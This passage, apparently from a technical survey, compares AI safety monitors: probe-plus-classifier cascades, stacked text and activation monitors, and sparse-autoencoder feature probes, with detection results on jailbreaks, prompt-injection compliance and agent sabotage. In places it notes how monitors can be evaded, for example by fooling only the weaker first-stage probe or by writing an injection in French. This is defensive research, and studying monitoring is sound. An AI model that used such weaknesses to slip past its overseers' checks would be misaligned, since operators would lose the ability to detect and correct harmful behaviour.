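The first reason to use a cascade is to save compute. If the first monitor uses c1 units of compute per case, the more compute-intensive second monitor uses c2, and a fraction *f* of cases goes on to the second, the average compute per case is c1 + *f*·c2. A probe uses close to zero compute, so a cascade that starts with a probe and sends on 10% of cases uses about a tenth as much as running the second monitor on all of them. The designer still has to choose which cases to send on and what to do with the second score.

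McKenzie and colleagues combined a probe on Llama-3.3-70B with language-model classifiers of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The probe scored the stakes of every conversation, and a classifier then scored the *k*% of conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median. With *k* = 20, these were the ones between the 40th and 60th percentiles. These conversations received the average of the two scores, and the rest kept the probe's score. The researchers treated scores near the median, rather than near 0.5, as the most uncertain because the probe tended to underestimate the stakes. They also tried sending the classifier the conversations with the highest or lowest probe scores, and replacing the probe's score with the classifier's, but these variants did less consistently well.

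They varied *k* from 10 to 100 and averaged the AUROC over six test datasets. In their main comparison, combining the probe with a classifier worked better than using either alone, except when the classifier was the one that used the most compute, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. That cascade still came close to the large model's performance with a fraction of the compute. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the cascade needed to send on only 40% of conversations to match the classifier's performance when run on all of them.

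The weaker partner mentioned earlier, which still improved on the probe when their scores were averaged, was a fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B. When the same model was only prompted, not fine-tuned, the combination did much worse than the probe alone. An average gives the partner half the weight however poor it is, while a stacked model fitted to the same cases would probably have given it much less.

How well this way of choosing cases works depends on how common dangerous conversations are. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median lay near the boundary between the classes. If only one conversation in a thousand is dangerous, the median conversation is an ordinary safe one, and a decent probe will rank most dangerous conversations far above the band that goes to the classifier. McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend median routing for deployment; they expect operators there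 to use the high-stakes score to flag conversations for further processing.

Averaging also limits how many detections the classifier can add at a strict threshold. Suppose the conversations that go to the classifier have probe scores between 0.3 and 0.7. The average of the two scores can't exceed 0.85, even if the classifier gives a score of 1. At a threshold of 0.9, the cascade would raise the same alarms as the probe alone. A cascade can therefore have a higher AUROC than the probe without detecting more at a low false positive rate.

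### Two thresholds

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using two thresholds. Its probe reads the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A request that scores below the lower threshold passes, and one that scores above the upper threshold sets off the alarm. A request that scores between the two goes to a prompted Gemini model, whose classification replaces the probe's.

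The procedure for choosing the thresholds starts with a policy that sends every request to the language model, then removes requests from both ends of the probe's ranking. It compares steps by how much error they add per call avoided. Suppose that passing the 100 lowest-scoring requests without a call adds 0.1 percentage points of error, and that raising the alarm on the 20 highest-scoring ones without a call also adds 0.1 points. The added error per call avoided is 0.001 points at the bottom and 0.005 at the top, so the lower threshold should move first. A step can also reduce error, because the probe is sometimes right when the language model is wrong.

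Kramár and colleagues compared monitors by their loss, a weighted average of error rates on nine test sets. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The loss was 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and 2.64% for the probe they selected. A cascade of the probe and Flash had a lower loss than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of Flash's inference cost. Pairing the probe with Flash also worked better than pairing it with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every budget.

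The saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. The methods' confidence intervals overlapped in most settings. The researchers also identified the best settings from the test results, which favours the cascade, though they argue this matters little because they varied only one parameter.

The two monitors failed on different attacks. On jailbreaks that were already public, the probe missed 2.4% and Flash missed 8.7%. On attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. A cascade can exploit such differences only when the probe is uncertain about the cases it gets wrong, because the cascade doesn't send Flash any attack that the probe confidently passes.

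In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested cascades for detecting prompts that seek information about biological weapons. The first stage passed every prompt scoring below a threshold as harmless and sent the rest to a large classifier, which made the final decision. With a probe as the first stage, the cascade used less than a tenth of the compute of the large classifier alone, without a significant loss of performance. Some cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone, even though they did not average the two monitors' scores. The researchers explain that the monitors' errors were uncorrelated, so the first stage removed many more false alarms than real attacks.

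But the second stage only checks what the probe sends on. If the probe sends on 95% of attacks, the cascade can't catch more than 95%, and an attacker only has to fool the probe, the weaker of the two monitors. The researchers made about 4,000 of their attack prompts by transforming a fixed set of dangerous questions, and another 2,500 came from people trying to break other classifiers. Nobody attacked the probe itself, so the results don't measure how easily someone could evade it on purpose.

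Anthropic's later system, Constitutional Classifiers++, did face people trying to break it. Cunningham and colleagues built it as a cascade. A linear probe screens every exchange between a user and the model, and suspicious exchanges go to a second stage that combines the probe's score with that of a fine-tuned text classifier.

An earlier version had a small language model as its first stage. That model used about a third as much computation per exchange as the second-stage classifier, but it ran on all traffic while the classifier ran on about 10%, so the first stage accounted for roughly 77% of the total computation. The version with probes used about one-eighth as much computation. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the new system adds about 1% in computation, compared with 23.7% for the company's first generation of classifiers.

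In a trial on production traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts to break it, nobody found a single strategy that got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. The attackers faced the complete system, so this result doesn't show how much of its robustness came from combining the two scores.

### Named features in a cascade

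In all of these cascades, the partner that uses more compute is a text classifier that reads the conversation and returns one score or verdict. None of them uses a set of named features in that role, so the results don't show how much named features would add to a probe. The compute formula and the method of choosing two thresholds apply to any partner. Any partner also needs to make different errors from the probe, and researchers have to measure this again for each set of named features.

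A cascade makes sense only for named features that take a lot of compute. Word counts, tool names and text lengths take almost none, so an operator can compute them for every case and use stacking. Written questions take much more. Asking 30 questions about each of 10,000 tool results requires 300,000 answers, but only 15,000 if the probe passes on 5% of the results.

This saving leaves some alarms without an explanation. A tool result that scores above the upper threshold sets off the alarm before the questions are asked, so the reviewer sees only the probe's score. Since alarms are rare, the operator can ask the questions about those cases too with little extra computation. The answers may help the reviewer judge the case, but they played no part in raising the alarm.

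The table compares the designs for a monitor with 30 named features and a probe. It splits stacking into two versions because the second model can receive either the named features themselves or the score of a separate monitor built on them.

| Design | Labelled data needed | Run-time cost | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | Most, to fit thousands of weights and tune two penalties together | All named features for every case | Low, because activations can duplicate or outweigh the named features |
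| Stacking two scores | Enough to train each monitor, plus a little for three coefficients | Both monitors for every case | Each monitor's share of the score, but no reasons within it |
| Stacking named features with a probe's score | Enough to train the probe and fit 31 weights | All named features for every case | A contribution from each named feature, and an unexplained one from the probe |
| Cascade | Enough to train the probe and set two thresholds, with unsafe cases among the uncertain ones | The probe for every case, the named features for a fraction | Named reasons only for the cases sent on |

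## Adding activations to text and metadata features

The obvious named features to pair with a probe are those that are easy to compute, such as word counts, tool names and text lengths. In the most direct test of this pairing, Gao built three monitors in each of four settings: an observable monitor from the visible text and its metadata, an activation monitor from a probe, and a joint monitor that stacked the two using out-of-fold scores. The joint monitor clearly improved on the observable one in two settings. It also improved noticeably on the probe in only one, and Gao gives no confidence interval for that improvement.

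### Gao's four settings

The Models Under Pressure setting uses McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations. The monitor must recognise from a single input whether the stakes are high. The observable features record only which words occur. Gao does not name the model whose activations the probe used.

LASR is a set of requests to Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. The task is to predict, before the model writes any tokens, whether it will refuse a request. The observable monitor used lexical features and three forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that read the same request. The probe used an average of the activations at layer 12.

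In the AgentDojo setting, the bill example from earlier, the monitor predicts whether an agent running on Qwen2.5-7B will follow an injected instruction. The observable monitor combined TF-IDF, the tool and application names, and three forecasts from the 14B model. The probe used layer 14 activations at the last token of the prompt.

ST-WebAgentBench tests agents that work in a web browser. Gao used its tasks in SuiteCRM, a program for managing customer records, and had the monitor predict, before each browser action, whether the agent would fail. The probe and the observable features had the same design as for AgentDojo.

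Gao fixed the whole procedure for AgentDojo and ST-WebAgentBench before running those tests. The analyses of Models Under Pressure and LASR are retrospective, because Gao had already seen earlier results on both benchmarks.

Gao set two thresholds for each monitor, one to allow at most 5% false alarms and the other at most 10%. Gao chose them using cases outside the test set and a cautious rule that a later section describes. The table gives each threshold's FPR and TPR on the test cases.

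| Setting | Monitor | AUROC | FPR, 5% budget | TPR, 5% budget | FPR, 10% budget | TPR, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | Observable | 0.940 | 0.3% | 37.8% | 5.0% | 66.6% |
| | Activations | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| | Joint | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| LASR | Observable | 0.899 | 4.7% | 61.3% | 11.8% | 74.1% |
| | Activations | 0.934 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
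| | Joint | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | Observable | 0.786 | 2.7% | 5.3% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| | Activations | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
| | Joint | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | Observable | 0.850 | – | – | – | – |
| | Activations | 0.874 | – | – | – | – |
| | Joint | 0.871 | – | – | – | – |

Gao had too few safe calibration cases to set a threshold for ST-WebAgentBench, so there are no detection rates for it. The AgentDojo figures are for whole test cases, each with up to ten attempts. A case counts as a detection if the alarm goes off on any attempt the agent obeyed, and as a false alarm if it goes off on any attempt the agent ignored, so one case can count as both.

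### Better than the text, or better than both

The detection rates in a column are not strictly comparable, because monitors with the same budget had different false-alarm rates. At the 10% budget on Models Under Pressure, the observable monitor had a detection rate of 66.6%, compared with 64.6% for the probe, but it also raised two and a half times as many false alarms.

A fairer comparison of false alarms uses thresholds at which the monitors catch about the same share of unsafe cases. On Models Under Pressure, the joint monitor caught 64.2% of high-stakes inputs at a false positive rate of 0.7%. The probe caught 64.6% at a rate of 2.0%, and the observable monitor caught 66.6% at 5.0%. These differences are proportionally large but rest on few cases. The published rates are consistent with a test set containing 302 safe inputs, which would mean 2, 6 and 15 false alarms, respectively.

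Gao's confidence intervals support a gain over the observable monitor in two settings. On Models Under Pressure, adding the activations raised detection at the 5% budget by 26.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 15.3 to 42.7. At the 10% budget, the gain was 7.6 points and the interval included zero, but the observable monitor's false positive rate was more than twice the joint monitor's. On LASR, the gains were 10.6 points (7.5 to 13.9) at the 5% budget and 4.1 points (1.2 to 6.9) at the 10% budget, and the joint monitor also had a lower false positive rate at both. Of the 969 test requests in LASR, 207 also occur in its training data. On the other 762, the gains were 8.3 and 3.4 points, and both intervals still excluded zero.

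These gains matter to an operator who has a text monitor and is considering adding a probe. For an operator who already has the probe, adding the text features did not help on LASR. The joint monitor and the probe alone both caught 71.9% at the 5% budget, and the joint monitor raised slightly more false alarms. Replacing the text monitor with the probe would have worked as well as combining them.

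The joint monitor clearly outperformed both of its parts only on Models Under Pressure. At the 5% budget, its detection rate was 14.2 points higher than the probe's, with fewer false alarms. Gao's appendix gives intervals comparing the joint monitor and the probe with the observable monitor, but none comparing the joint monitor with the probe. The intervals for this setting and budget extend 11 and 16 points below their estimates, partly because Gao resampled whole medical specialties instead of single inputs. An interval calculated the same way for the 14.2-point gain might or might not exclude zero. The thresholds add uncertainty because each one at the 5% budget was the highest score among only 69 safe calibration inputs, so one unusual input could have moved it.

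On AgentDojo, the joint monitor, which adds the probe to the observable monitor, performed almost the same as the observable monitor alone. At the 10% budget, both monitors caught the same 22 of 38 cases, and each raised a false alarm on 15 of 75. The probe alone caught 20 and raised 14 false alarms. At the 5% budget, the observable monitor and the probe each caught two cases, and the joint monitor caught one. Gao rescored the test using only the first one, three or five attempts per case. In all three rescorings, the joint monitor caught fewer cases than the observable monitor at the 5% budget. With one attempt per case, it caught 2 of 14, and the observable monitor caught 5.

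On ST-WebAgentBench, the joint monitor's AUROC was 0.021 above the observable monitor's, with an interval from −0.010 to 0.057, and slightly below the probe's.

The gains over text appeared only in the two retrospective analyses, not in the two tests whose procedures were fixed in advance. The settings also differ in their targets, models and features, so fixing the procedure in advance may not explain the different results. Still, the pattern is a reason to treat the gain on Models Under Pressure as promising but in need of replication. Gao, the paper's author, also warns that the four settings are not a random sample of monitoring tasks.

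A probe can still be useful when combining it with text features doesn't improve performance. On AgentDojo, the probe ranked cases about as well as the observable monitor. Reading the activations added no measurable delay to a single request, while the observable monitor needed three forecasts from a model twice the size of the agent's. Gao did not match the monitors for computation, so the results don't show how well a text monitor would have done with as little computation as the probe.

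### Why words may help one probe and not another

The formula for combining two normally distributed scores gives a rough estimate of how much the signals overlapped. On Models Under Pressure, AUROCs of 0.940 and 0.945 combined to 0.957, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.68 within each class. Independent scores would have given 0.987. On LASR, the probe was so much better than the text monitor that the text score would add nothing if its correlation with the probe's score were 0.84, and the published AUROCs imply a correlation close to that. These estimates are rough because real scores are not exactly normal and a stacked model's weights are not perfect.

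Gao did not test why the overlap differs, so the explanations that follow are conjecture. One is that the monitors predict different kinds of things. Whether an input is high-stakes is a judgement about the text, and the label comes from outside the monitored model. A phrase like "chest pain" is direct evidence for that label, and a probe may lose some of this evidence when it condenses a long passage into one score. A refusal, by contrast, is produced by the monitored model, and a word in the request can affect it only through the model's processing of that word. The activations may therefore already contain most of what a word count could contribute. The same would apply to an agent that obeys an injection.

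The observable features also differed between settings. Only Models Under Pressure lacked the forecasts from the 14B model. These forecasts come from a large neural network that has read the same text as the monitored model, so a probe's mistakes may be more like a forecast's than a word count's. Gao's results can't separate these two explanations, because Models Under Pressure is both the only setting with purely lexical features and the only one whose target is a property of the text. Using the same features in all four settings would help.

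In AgentDojo, the monitors may also have detected the same easy cases, since every correct alarm at the 5% budget came from the simulated Slack application.

A benchmark can make two signals look redundant when they aren't. In the usual test, on applications seen in training, Kale and Vishwanath's seven position and length features nearly matched ordinary probes (AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 against 0.97 to 1.00), so activations seemed to add almost nothing. But when each attack was paired with the same moment without the injection, the seven features fell to 0.75 or below, while the probes kept a median of 0.87. Kale and Vishwanath then added such pairs to the training data, along with harmless text in the attack's formatting, and the probes' median rose to 0.98. The same data also improved a classifier that reads only text, so a fair comparison has to train both monitors on it. Gao's AgentDojo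 test largely avoids the position problem because it always scores the first step after an injected result.

The rule for combining the scores can also hide a gain. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, built a monitor for "policy mismatch", which occurs when a model helps with a risky request or refuses a harmless one. The monitor received one score for the risk of the request and one for whether the response was a refusal. A high refusal score indicates a mismatch only if the request is harmless, and a weighted sum cannot represent that dependence. The best weighted sum had an AUROC of 0.906, while a model that could also multiply the scores reached 0.976. When a stacked monitor shows no gain, adding the product of the two scores is worth trying before concluding that one is redundant.

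### Stronger text baselines

Adding activations helped most in Gao's test on Models Under Pressure, the only test where the observable monitor used words alone. McKenzie and colleagues had found that their best language-model monitor caught more high-stakes conversations than their best probe, so Gao's result on Models Under Pressure probably overstates how much activations would add to the best available text monitor.

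A simple text baseline can be hard to beat. Lee and Kondor trained probes on Qwen2.5-7B that detected toxic language and jailbreaks with AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.974. They also found that TF-IDF does well on some safety benchmarks, because harmful and harmless texts there often use different words. A high AUROC for a probe on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that activations are needed. TF-IDF did worse when Lee and Kondor withheld telling keywords, matched the vocabulary of the two classes, or trained on few labels. A probe is most likely to add something to word features under these conditions, which are common in practice because attackers can change their wording and new kinds of attack come with few labelled examples.

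The monitored model's visible behaviour is another baseline. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports that, at the same false-alarm rate, monitors using a model's internal signals detected harm no better than the model's own behaviour did. Refusals are easy to identify from the model's responses, so they are a natural feature to include before measuring what a probe adds.

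In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) compared probes with much stronger text monitors. They collected responses from Qwen2.5-32B to harmful requests under two jailbreaks, a role-play and an instruction not to refuse. The monitors had to tell harmful responses from safe ones. Four probes read layer 48 and differed in how they pooled the tokens. One text monitor was a Qwen2.5-7B model fine-tuned on the same 20,000 examples used for the probes. The other was Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier with 4 billion parameters, used without further training.

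| Monitor | AUROC | TPR / FPR, threshold set for 1% | TPR / FPR, threshold set for 5% | Extra computation per response (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, average over all tokens | 0.982 | 89.6% / 3.9% | 98.6% / 19.0% | 2.3 million |
| Probe, highest 16-token average | 0.971 | 92.8% / 6.8% | 96.2% / 12.2% | 4.5 million |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B | 0.995 | 92.8% / 0.2% | 98.3% / 6.2% | 7.0 trillion |
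| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 95.1% / 2.1% | 96.8% / 5.6% | 3.4 trillion |

The text monitors led the best probe by only 0.013 to 0.014 in AUROC, but the gap in false alarms was much wider. With thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the fine-tuned text monitor and the probe that takes the highest 16-token average each caught 92.8% of harmful responses. Of the 483 safe responses in the test, the text monitor wrongly flagged about 1 (0.2%) and the probe about 33 (6.8%). The researchers set the thresholds on only 51 safe responses, so the exact rates are unreliable, but the choice of threshold is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The labels probably favour the text monitors, because they depend on a language model's reading of the request and the response.

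Qwen3Guard needed about 760,000 times as much extra computation as the 16-token probe, but only because the probe reused activations that the monitored model had already computed. When Guan and colleagues instead got activations by running responses from two smaller models through Qwen2.5-32B, the probes lost this advantage. The best probe was also less accurate than the best text monitor, with an AUROC of 0.962 versus 0.978 on one model's responses and 0.887 versus 0.955 on the other's.

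The ranking also changed when the monitors had to raise an alarm while the response was still being written. Qwen3Guard caught 94.8% of harmful responses, with at least one false alarm on 5.8% of the safe ones. The 16-token probe caught 91.3%, with false alarms on 1.7%. The fine-tuned text monitor, which had been nearly perfect on complete responses, caught 57.5% and raised false alarms on 16.3%. A researcher testing whether activations add to a text monitor should therefore compare the two at the point when the monitor has to raise the alarm.

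Another experiment by Guan and colleagues shows how a weak baseline can exaggerate the advantage of activations. They tried to predict, before a small reasoning model began its answer, whether the answer would be harmful. Text monitors given only the request did no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.51, while the best probe reached 0.70. But the probe used activations from the model's chain of thought. When given the same reasoning as text, the monitors reached 0.67 and 0.65. They were also better than the probe at telling harmful from safe attempts at the same request, with AUROCs of 0.71 and 0.80 against 0.60. The probe's initial advantage came mostly from access to the reasoning, so an operator who can read the chain of thought could get it without a probe.

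Activation probes sometimes outperform strong text monitors. *Telling FIBS* tested monitors on AI agents that sabotage their tasks. Its text monitors were language models that read the transcript. On one set of steps, for each of three large agents, a probe that read the agent's activations on a follow-up question had a higher AUROC than every other monitor and caught more sabotage at an FPR of 1%. The paper set at least some of its thresholds on the same data it reports results for, which inflates the detection rates but does not affect the AUROCs. Probes may be better suited to detecting sabotage than harmful responses, because an agent can hide sabotage in steps that look ordinary to a reader.

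Guan and colleagues compared probes and text monitors as alternatives, so their results don't show whether adding a probe would improve a text monitor that already has an AUROC of 0.995. Anthropic's experiments with Constitutional Classifiers++ suggest that it could, since adding a probe to a large fine-tuned text classifier improved detection. But fine-tuned classifiers, like probes, have no named features, so an operator who uses one in place of word counts and tool names may catch more attacks but loses the features a reviewer could read.

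## Adding SAE features to activations

A sparse autoencoder computes its features from the activations, so anyone who has the activations can compute the features too. If A is the activation vector at one layer and token, and S is the set of SAE features computed from it, then

I(Y; S | A) = 0,

for the same reason that activations add no information to the full text. Adding S to a probe can still help if the features make something in A easier to learn, or if they come from tokens or layers that the probe doesn't use. The published results are mostly negative, and the extra tokens account for much of the advantage in the positive ones.

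### Why a dictionary of concepts might help

Suppose a researcher has only 20 labelled runs of the agent in the bill example, and each activation vector has 3,584 numbers, as in Gemma-2-9B. With so few cases, a linear probe will easily overfit. If the SAE has a feature for "instruction addressed to an assistant", the researcher only needs to fit one weight and a threshold.

The same feature might also generalize better to new data. A probe trained on bank documents may learn a direction that mixes orders to the assistant with banking vocabulary, and then do worse on Slack messages. A feature that represents only the orders would not have this problem.

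Both arguments assume that the researcher can find the right feature, which is hard with few labels. If a dictionary had 16,000 features, each active at random in half of all cases, about 16 of them would perfectly match the labels on ten cases by chance (16,000 divided by 2¹⁰).

### 113 tasks and a quiver of arrows

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested these hopes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Some depended on a word or topic, such as deciding whether a text message was spam. Others were harder, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or whether a newspaper ran a headline on its front page. A few concerned toxic or hateful text, but none involved an AI agent.

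The researchers ran Gemma-2-9B on each text and stored the last token's activations at layer 20. They applied ready-made SAEs with dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features. Like Tillman and Mossing, they kept the 16 or 128 features whose averages differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on those.

This selection method favours features with large values. A feature with a value of 20 in 30% of positive cases and 10% of negative ones has a difference of 4. A feature with a value of 2 in every positive case and 0 in every negative one separates the classes perfectly but has a difference of only 2.

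The baselines used the activations directly. They were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, each with ten settings to choose from.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes would help a practitioner who already has these baselines. In their "quiver of arrows" test, the practitioner picks the method with the highest validation AUROC for each task and uses it on the test data. The researchers ran this procedure with and without SAE probes among the available methods and compared the two test scores. Adding SAE probes can lower the test score. Suppose an SAE probe scores 0.91 on validation data and the best baseline scores 0.90, so the practitioner picks the SAE probe. If the SAE probe then scores 0.87 on test data and the baseline scores 0.89, the practitioner's test score is 0.02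 lower than it would have been without SAE probes.

With up to 1,024 training cases per task, the procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test AUROC fell slightly. The researchers expected little from SAEs under such easy conditions, so they made the tasks harder in several ways:

- They cut the number of training cases to as few as two.
- They varied the share of positive cases from 5% to 95%.
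- They flipped up to half of the training labels.
- They tested probes on texts that differed from the training data, which the next subsection covers.

When training cases were few or classes were unbalanced, adding SAE probes to the quiver did not improve average performance at any level of difficulty, although the procedure picked them for as many as 40 tasks. With very few training cases, it picked them mostly because several methods had perfect validation scores and the researchers broke ties in favour of SAEs. Flipped labels make validation scores unreliable, so for that condition the researchers compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe did worse on average. Results for these conditions were similar on Llama-3.1-8B, although SAE probes beat the baselines on a few tasks there.

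The test's design could have biased the result in either direction. Including several SAE probes makes it more likely that one gets a high validation score by chance, which works against SAEs. But the researchers also chose the SAEs and the number of features partly from test scores, which works in their favour. The best SAE probe also did worse on average than the best baseline in a direct comparison without the quiver.

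The larger limitation for hybrid monitors is that the quiver picks one method per task and never combines scores, so it can't measure any gain from stacking. The result shows that SAE probes are poor replacements for activation probes, but it is weaker evidence about whether adding them to activation probes helps.

One experiment suggests that classifiers trained on SAE features and classifiers trained on activations do sometimes make different errors. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that many labels looked wrong in CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with the original label for 25% of them. On those sentences, a single SAE feature that is active on ungrammatical text agreed with the corrected labels far more often than logistic regression on the activations did. A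 classifier with one input has little room to learn labelling mistakes. But the two had about the same accuracy over all the sentences, so the single feature must have done worse where the original labels were right.

SAE features also helped the researchers find a flaw in a dataset of human and ChatGPT texts. A feature that separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82 was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts usually ended in a full stop, while the human ones more often ended in a space. The researchers could have found this without an SAE, because the ordinary probe also gave its highest scores to punctuation when they ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text. The SAE was more practical because a public website already had labels for its features.

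### New languages and new settings

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes generalise better to unfamiliar data, using shifted versions of eight tasks. They translated some texts, changed the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in others, and used existing harder versions of two language tests. Overall, logistic regression on the activations generalised better than the SAE probe.

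A feature can fail at a task even when its label matches the task. A feature labelled "mentions of living rooms or parlors" detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations, its AUROC fell to 0.64, and it did not activate at all on the French phrase. If a monitor's feature for orders to an assistant had the same limitation, an attacker could evade it by writing the injection in French.

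The researchers also tried to use the labels to repair SAE probes. For three shifted tasks, they took the eight features whose averages differed most and asked a language model to rank them by how relevant their labels were. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, but the third task needed all eight. These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift.

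In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) tried to detect one abstract concept, whether Gemma 2 had enough information to answer a question, in more varied settings. They trained on reading-comprehension questions and tested on yes-or-no questions, equations with missing values, and questions about the ages of real and invented celebrities. On the training domain, a linear probe was about 90% accurate and the best single SAE features were about 80% accurate. Both performed inconsistently on the other domains. The probe did badly on the celebrity questions, where a few SAE features did well, but the SAE features did badly on the yes-or-no questions.

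A hybrid monitor could benefit from features that work where the probe fails, but only if its designer can identify them in advance. Heindrich and colleagues found features that worked well for the celebrity questions and the equations at an earlier layer, but a search on the training domain did not select them. Combining several of the selected features improved accuracy on that domain, but in new domains the combination did no better than the best single feature.

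### Why OpenAI's result looked better

Tillman and Mossing reached a more favourable conclusion about SAEs than Kantamneni and colleagues did. On a version of GPT-4o, they tested monitors for harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and the sentiment of film reviews. Their SAE probes beat probes on the raw activations, except on sentiment when labels were scarce. The two studies differed in their models, their tasks, and the number of tokens each probe could use.

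Their SAE probes used each feature's maximum over the passage (max-pooling), while the raw probes used only the last token. A threat in the second sentence of a long message therefore reaches the SAE probe directly, but reaches the raw probe only if the model has carried the information forward to the last token. Sentiment was the exception. SAE probes did better on that task with the last token than with max-pooling, probably because the last token already contains most of the signal.

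Tillman and Mossing tried two ways of pooling the raw activations, and both made the probe worse. Averaging over all tokens dilutes a brief signal. Max-pooling takes the maximum of each entry separately, but the individual entries of a raw vector have no meaning of their own. Suppose two tokens have vectors (3, −2) and (−1, 4), and a probe subtracts the second entry from the first. The tokens score 5 and −5, so the probe detects something on the first token. Max-pooling combines the vectors into (3, 4), which matches neither token and scores −1. An SAE feature is zero on most tokens, so its maximum usually comes from a token where the feature's concept occurs.

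The pooled method goes back to *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, an October 2024 report from Anthropic in which Bricken, Marcus and colleagues asked readers to treat their findings as preliminary. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, the report showed a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset, and its baseline max-pooled the raw activations, which works poorly.

A fairer baseline can learn which tokens matter. Kantamneni and colleagues trained probes that pool by attention:

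score = Σ*t* *a_t* (**h**_*t*·**v**), where *a_t* = exp(**h**_*t*·**q**) / Σ*s* exp(**h**_*s*·**q**).

Here **h**_*t* is the activation vector at token *t*. The learned vector **v** turns each token into a score, and the learned vector **q** determines how much weight that score gets. Suppose one token out of 100 has a score of 5 and the rest have 0. The plain average is 0.05. If **h**·**q** is 6 for that token and 0 for the others, that token gets 80% of the weight, and the pooled score is 4.0.

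The researchers drew 60 of their datasets at random to compare pooled and unpooled probes:

| SAE probe | Baseline | Datasets on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of last-token and max-pooled on validation data | Better of last-token and attention-pooled on validation data | 8.7% |

Tillman and Mossing's main comparison pooled only the SAE features, which raised the share of wins ninefold. More than half of those wins disappeared once the baseline could pool too. The shares do not match whole numbers of wins out of 60, but they do match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the comparison may rest on fewer than 60 datasets and a handful of wins.

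Tillman and Mossing report no attention-pooled probe, so we cannot tell from their results whether the SAE features would still outperform one. Their SAE probes also did worse than last-token raw probes in two of four transfer tests, in which probes trained on English text or multi-turn conversations were tested on other material. For an operator who already has a last-token probe, attention pooling is the natural upgrade to try first, since it needs no SAE.

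### Rules over about four features

In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) replaced the weighted sum with a short logical rule, and much of this monitor's performance also comes from access to more tokens. They turned each SAE feature into three yes-or-no inputs that record whether it was active on the last token, anywhere in the text, or at least twice. They kept the inputs whose frequency differed most between the two classes, then searched for accurate rules with at most five AND, OR or XOR operations. One illustrative rule flags a message as spam if a feature for offers was active anywhere and a feature for personal addresses was not active on the last token.

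They tested the rules on 24 of the tasks from Kantamneni and colleagues, again with Gemma-2-9B. On average, a rule used 3.8 SAE features and was 80.5% accurate. A probe with access to all 16,384 SAE features at layer 20 reached 81.7%, and the best activation probe reached 83.8%. The 95% confidence interval for the rules' accuracy minus the full SAE probe's was −3.6 to +1.3 points, so the rules may be clearly less accurate than that probe or slightly more accurate.

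The rules could use every token and all 42 layers, while the other probes could use only the last token at layer 20. When Spanioli and David limited the rules to that token and layer, accuracy fell to 74.0%, 7.6 points below the full SAE probe. The logical form itself did not reduce accuracy, since logistic regression, decision trees and other standard classifiers trained on the same few features were almost exactly as accurate as the rules.

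The rules' performance depended heavily on the kind of task. On 13 tasks where the label depends on which concepts occur in a text, such as spam or clickbait detection, the rules beat the full SAE probe by an average of 2.6 points. On 11 tasks that require comparing sentences or ideas, they trailed it by 5.6 points. The bill example involves both detecting whether a file contains an order to the assistant and comparing the account being paid with the one the user meant.

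A short rule also gives the same label to many different texts. In a task about sadness in tweets, 95% of the tweets had the same values on the first eight yes-or-no inputs as a tweet with the opposite label, so no rule over those inputs could label both correctly. A probe's score might separate such tweets, so a short rule over named inputs could plausibly complement a probe, but Spanioli and David did not test this. They also used only fixed sets of texts, not live agents.

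The rules greatly reduce the computation needed to use SAE features. Computing a full dictionary of 16,384 features takes about 59 million multiplications per token at each layer. Computing only the features in an average rule takes about 14,000, compared with 3,584 for a linear probe. An operator who wants only a few named features can leave out the rest of the dictionary.

### Putting both into one classifier

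Concatenation is the most direct test of adding SAE features to activations. Rahman, in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, a single-author preprint from 2026, introduced SAEGuardBench, which compares eight ways of detecting jailbreaks on six datasets and four models. Probes on SAE features did worse than probes on raw activations on every model:

| Model | AUROC, raw activations | AUROC, SAE features |
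|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.949 | 0.712 |
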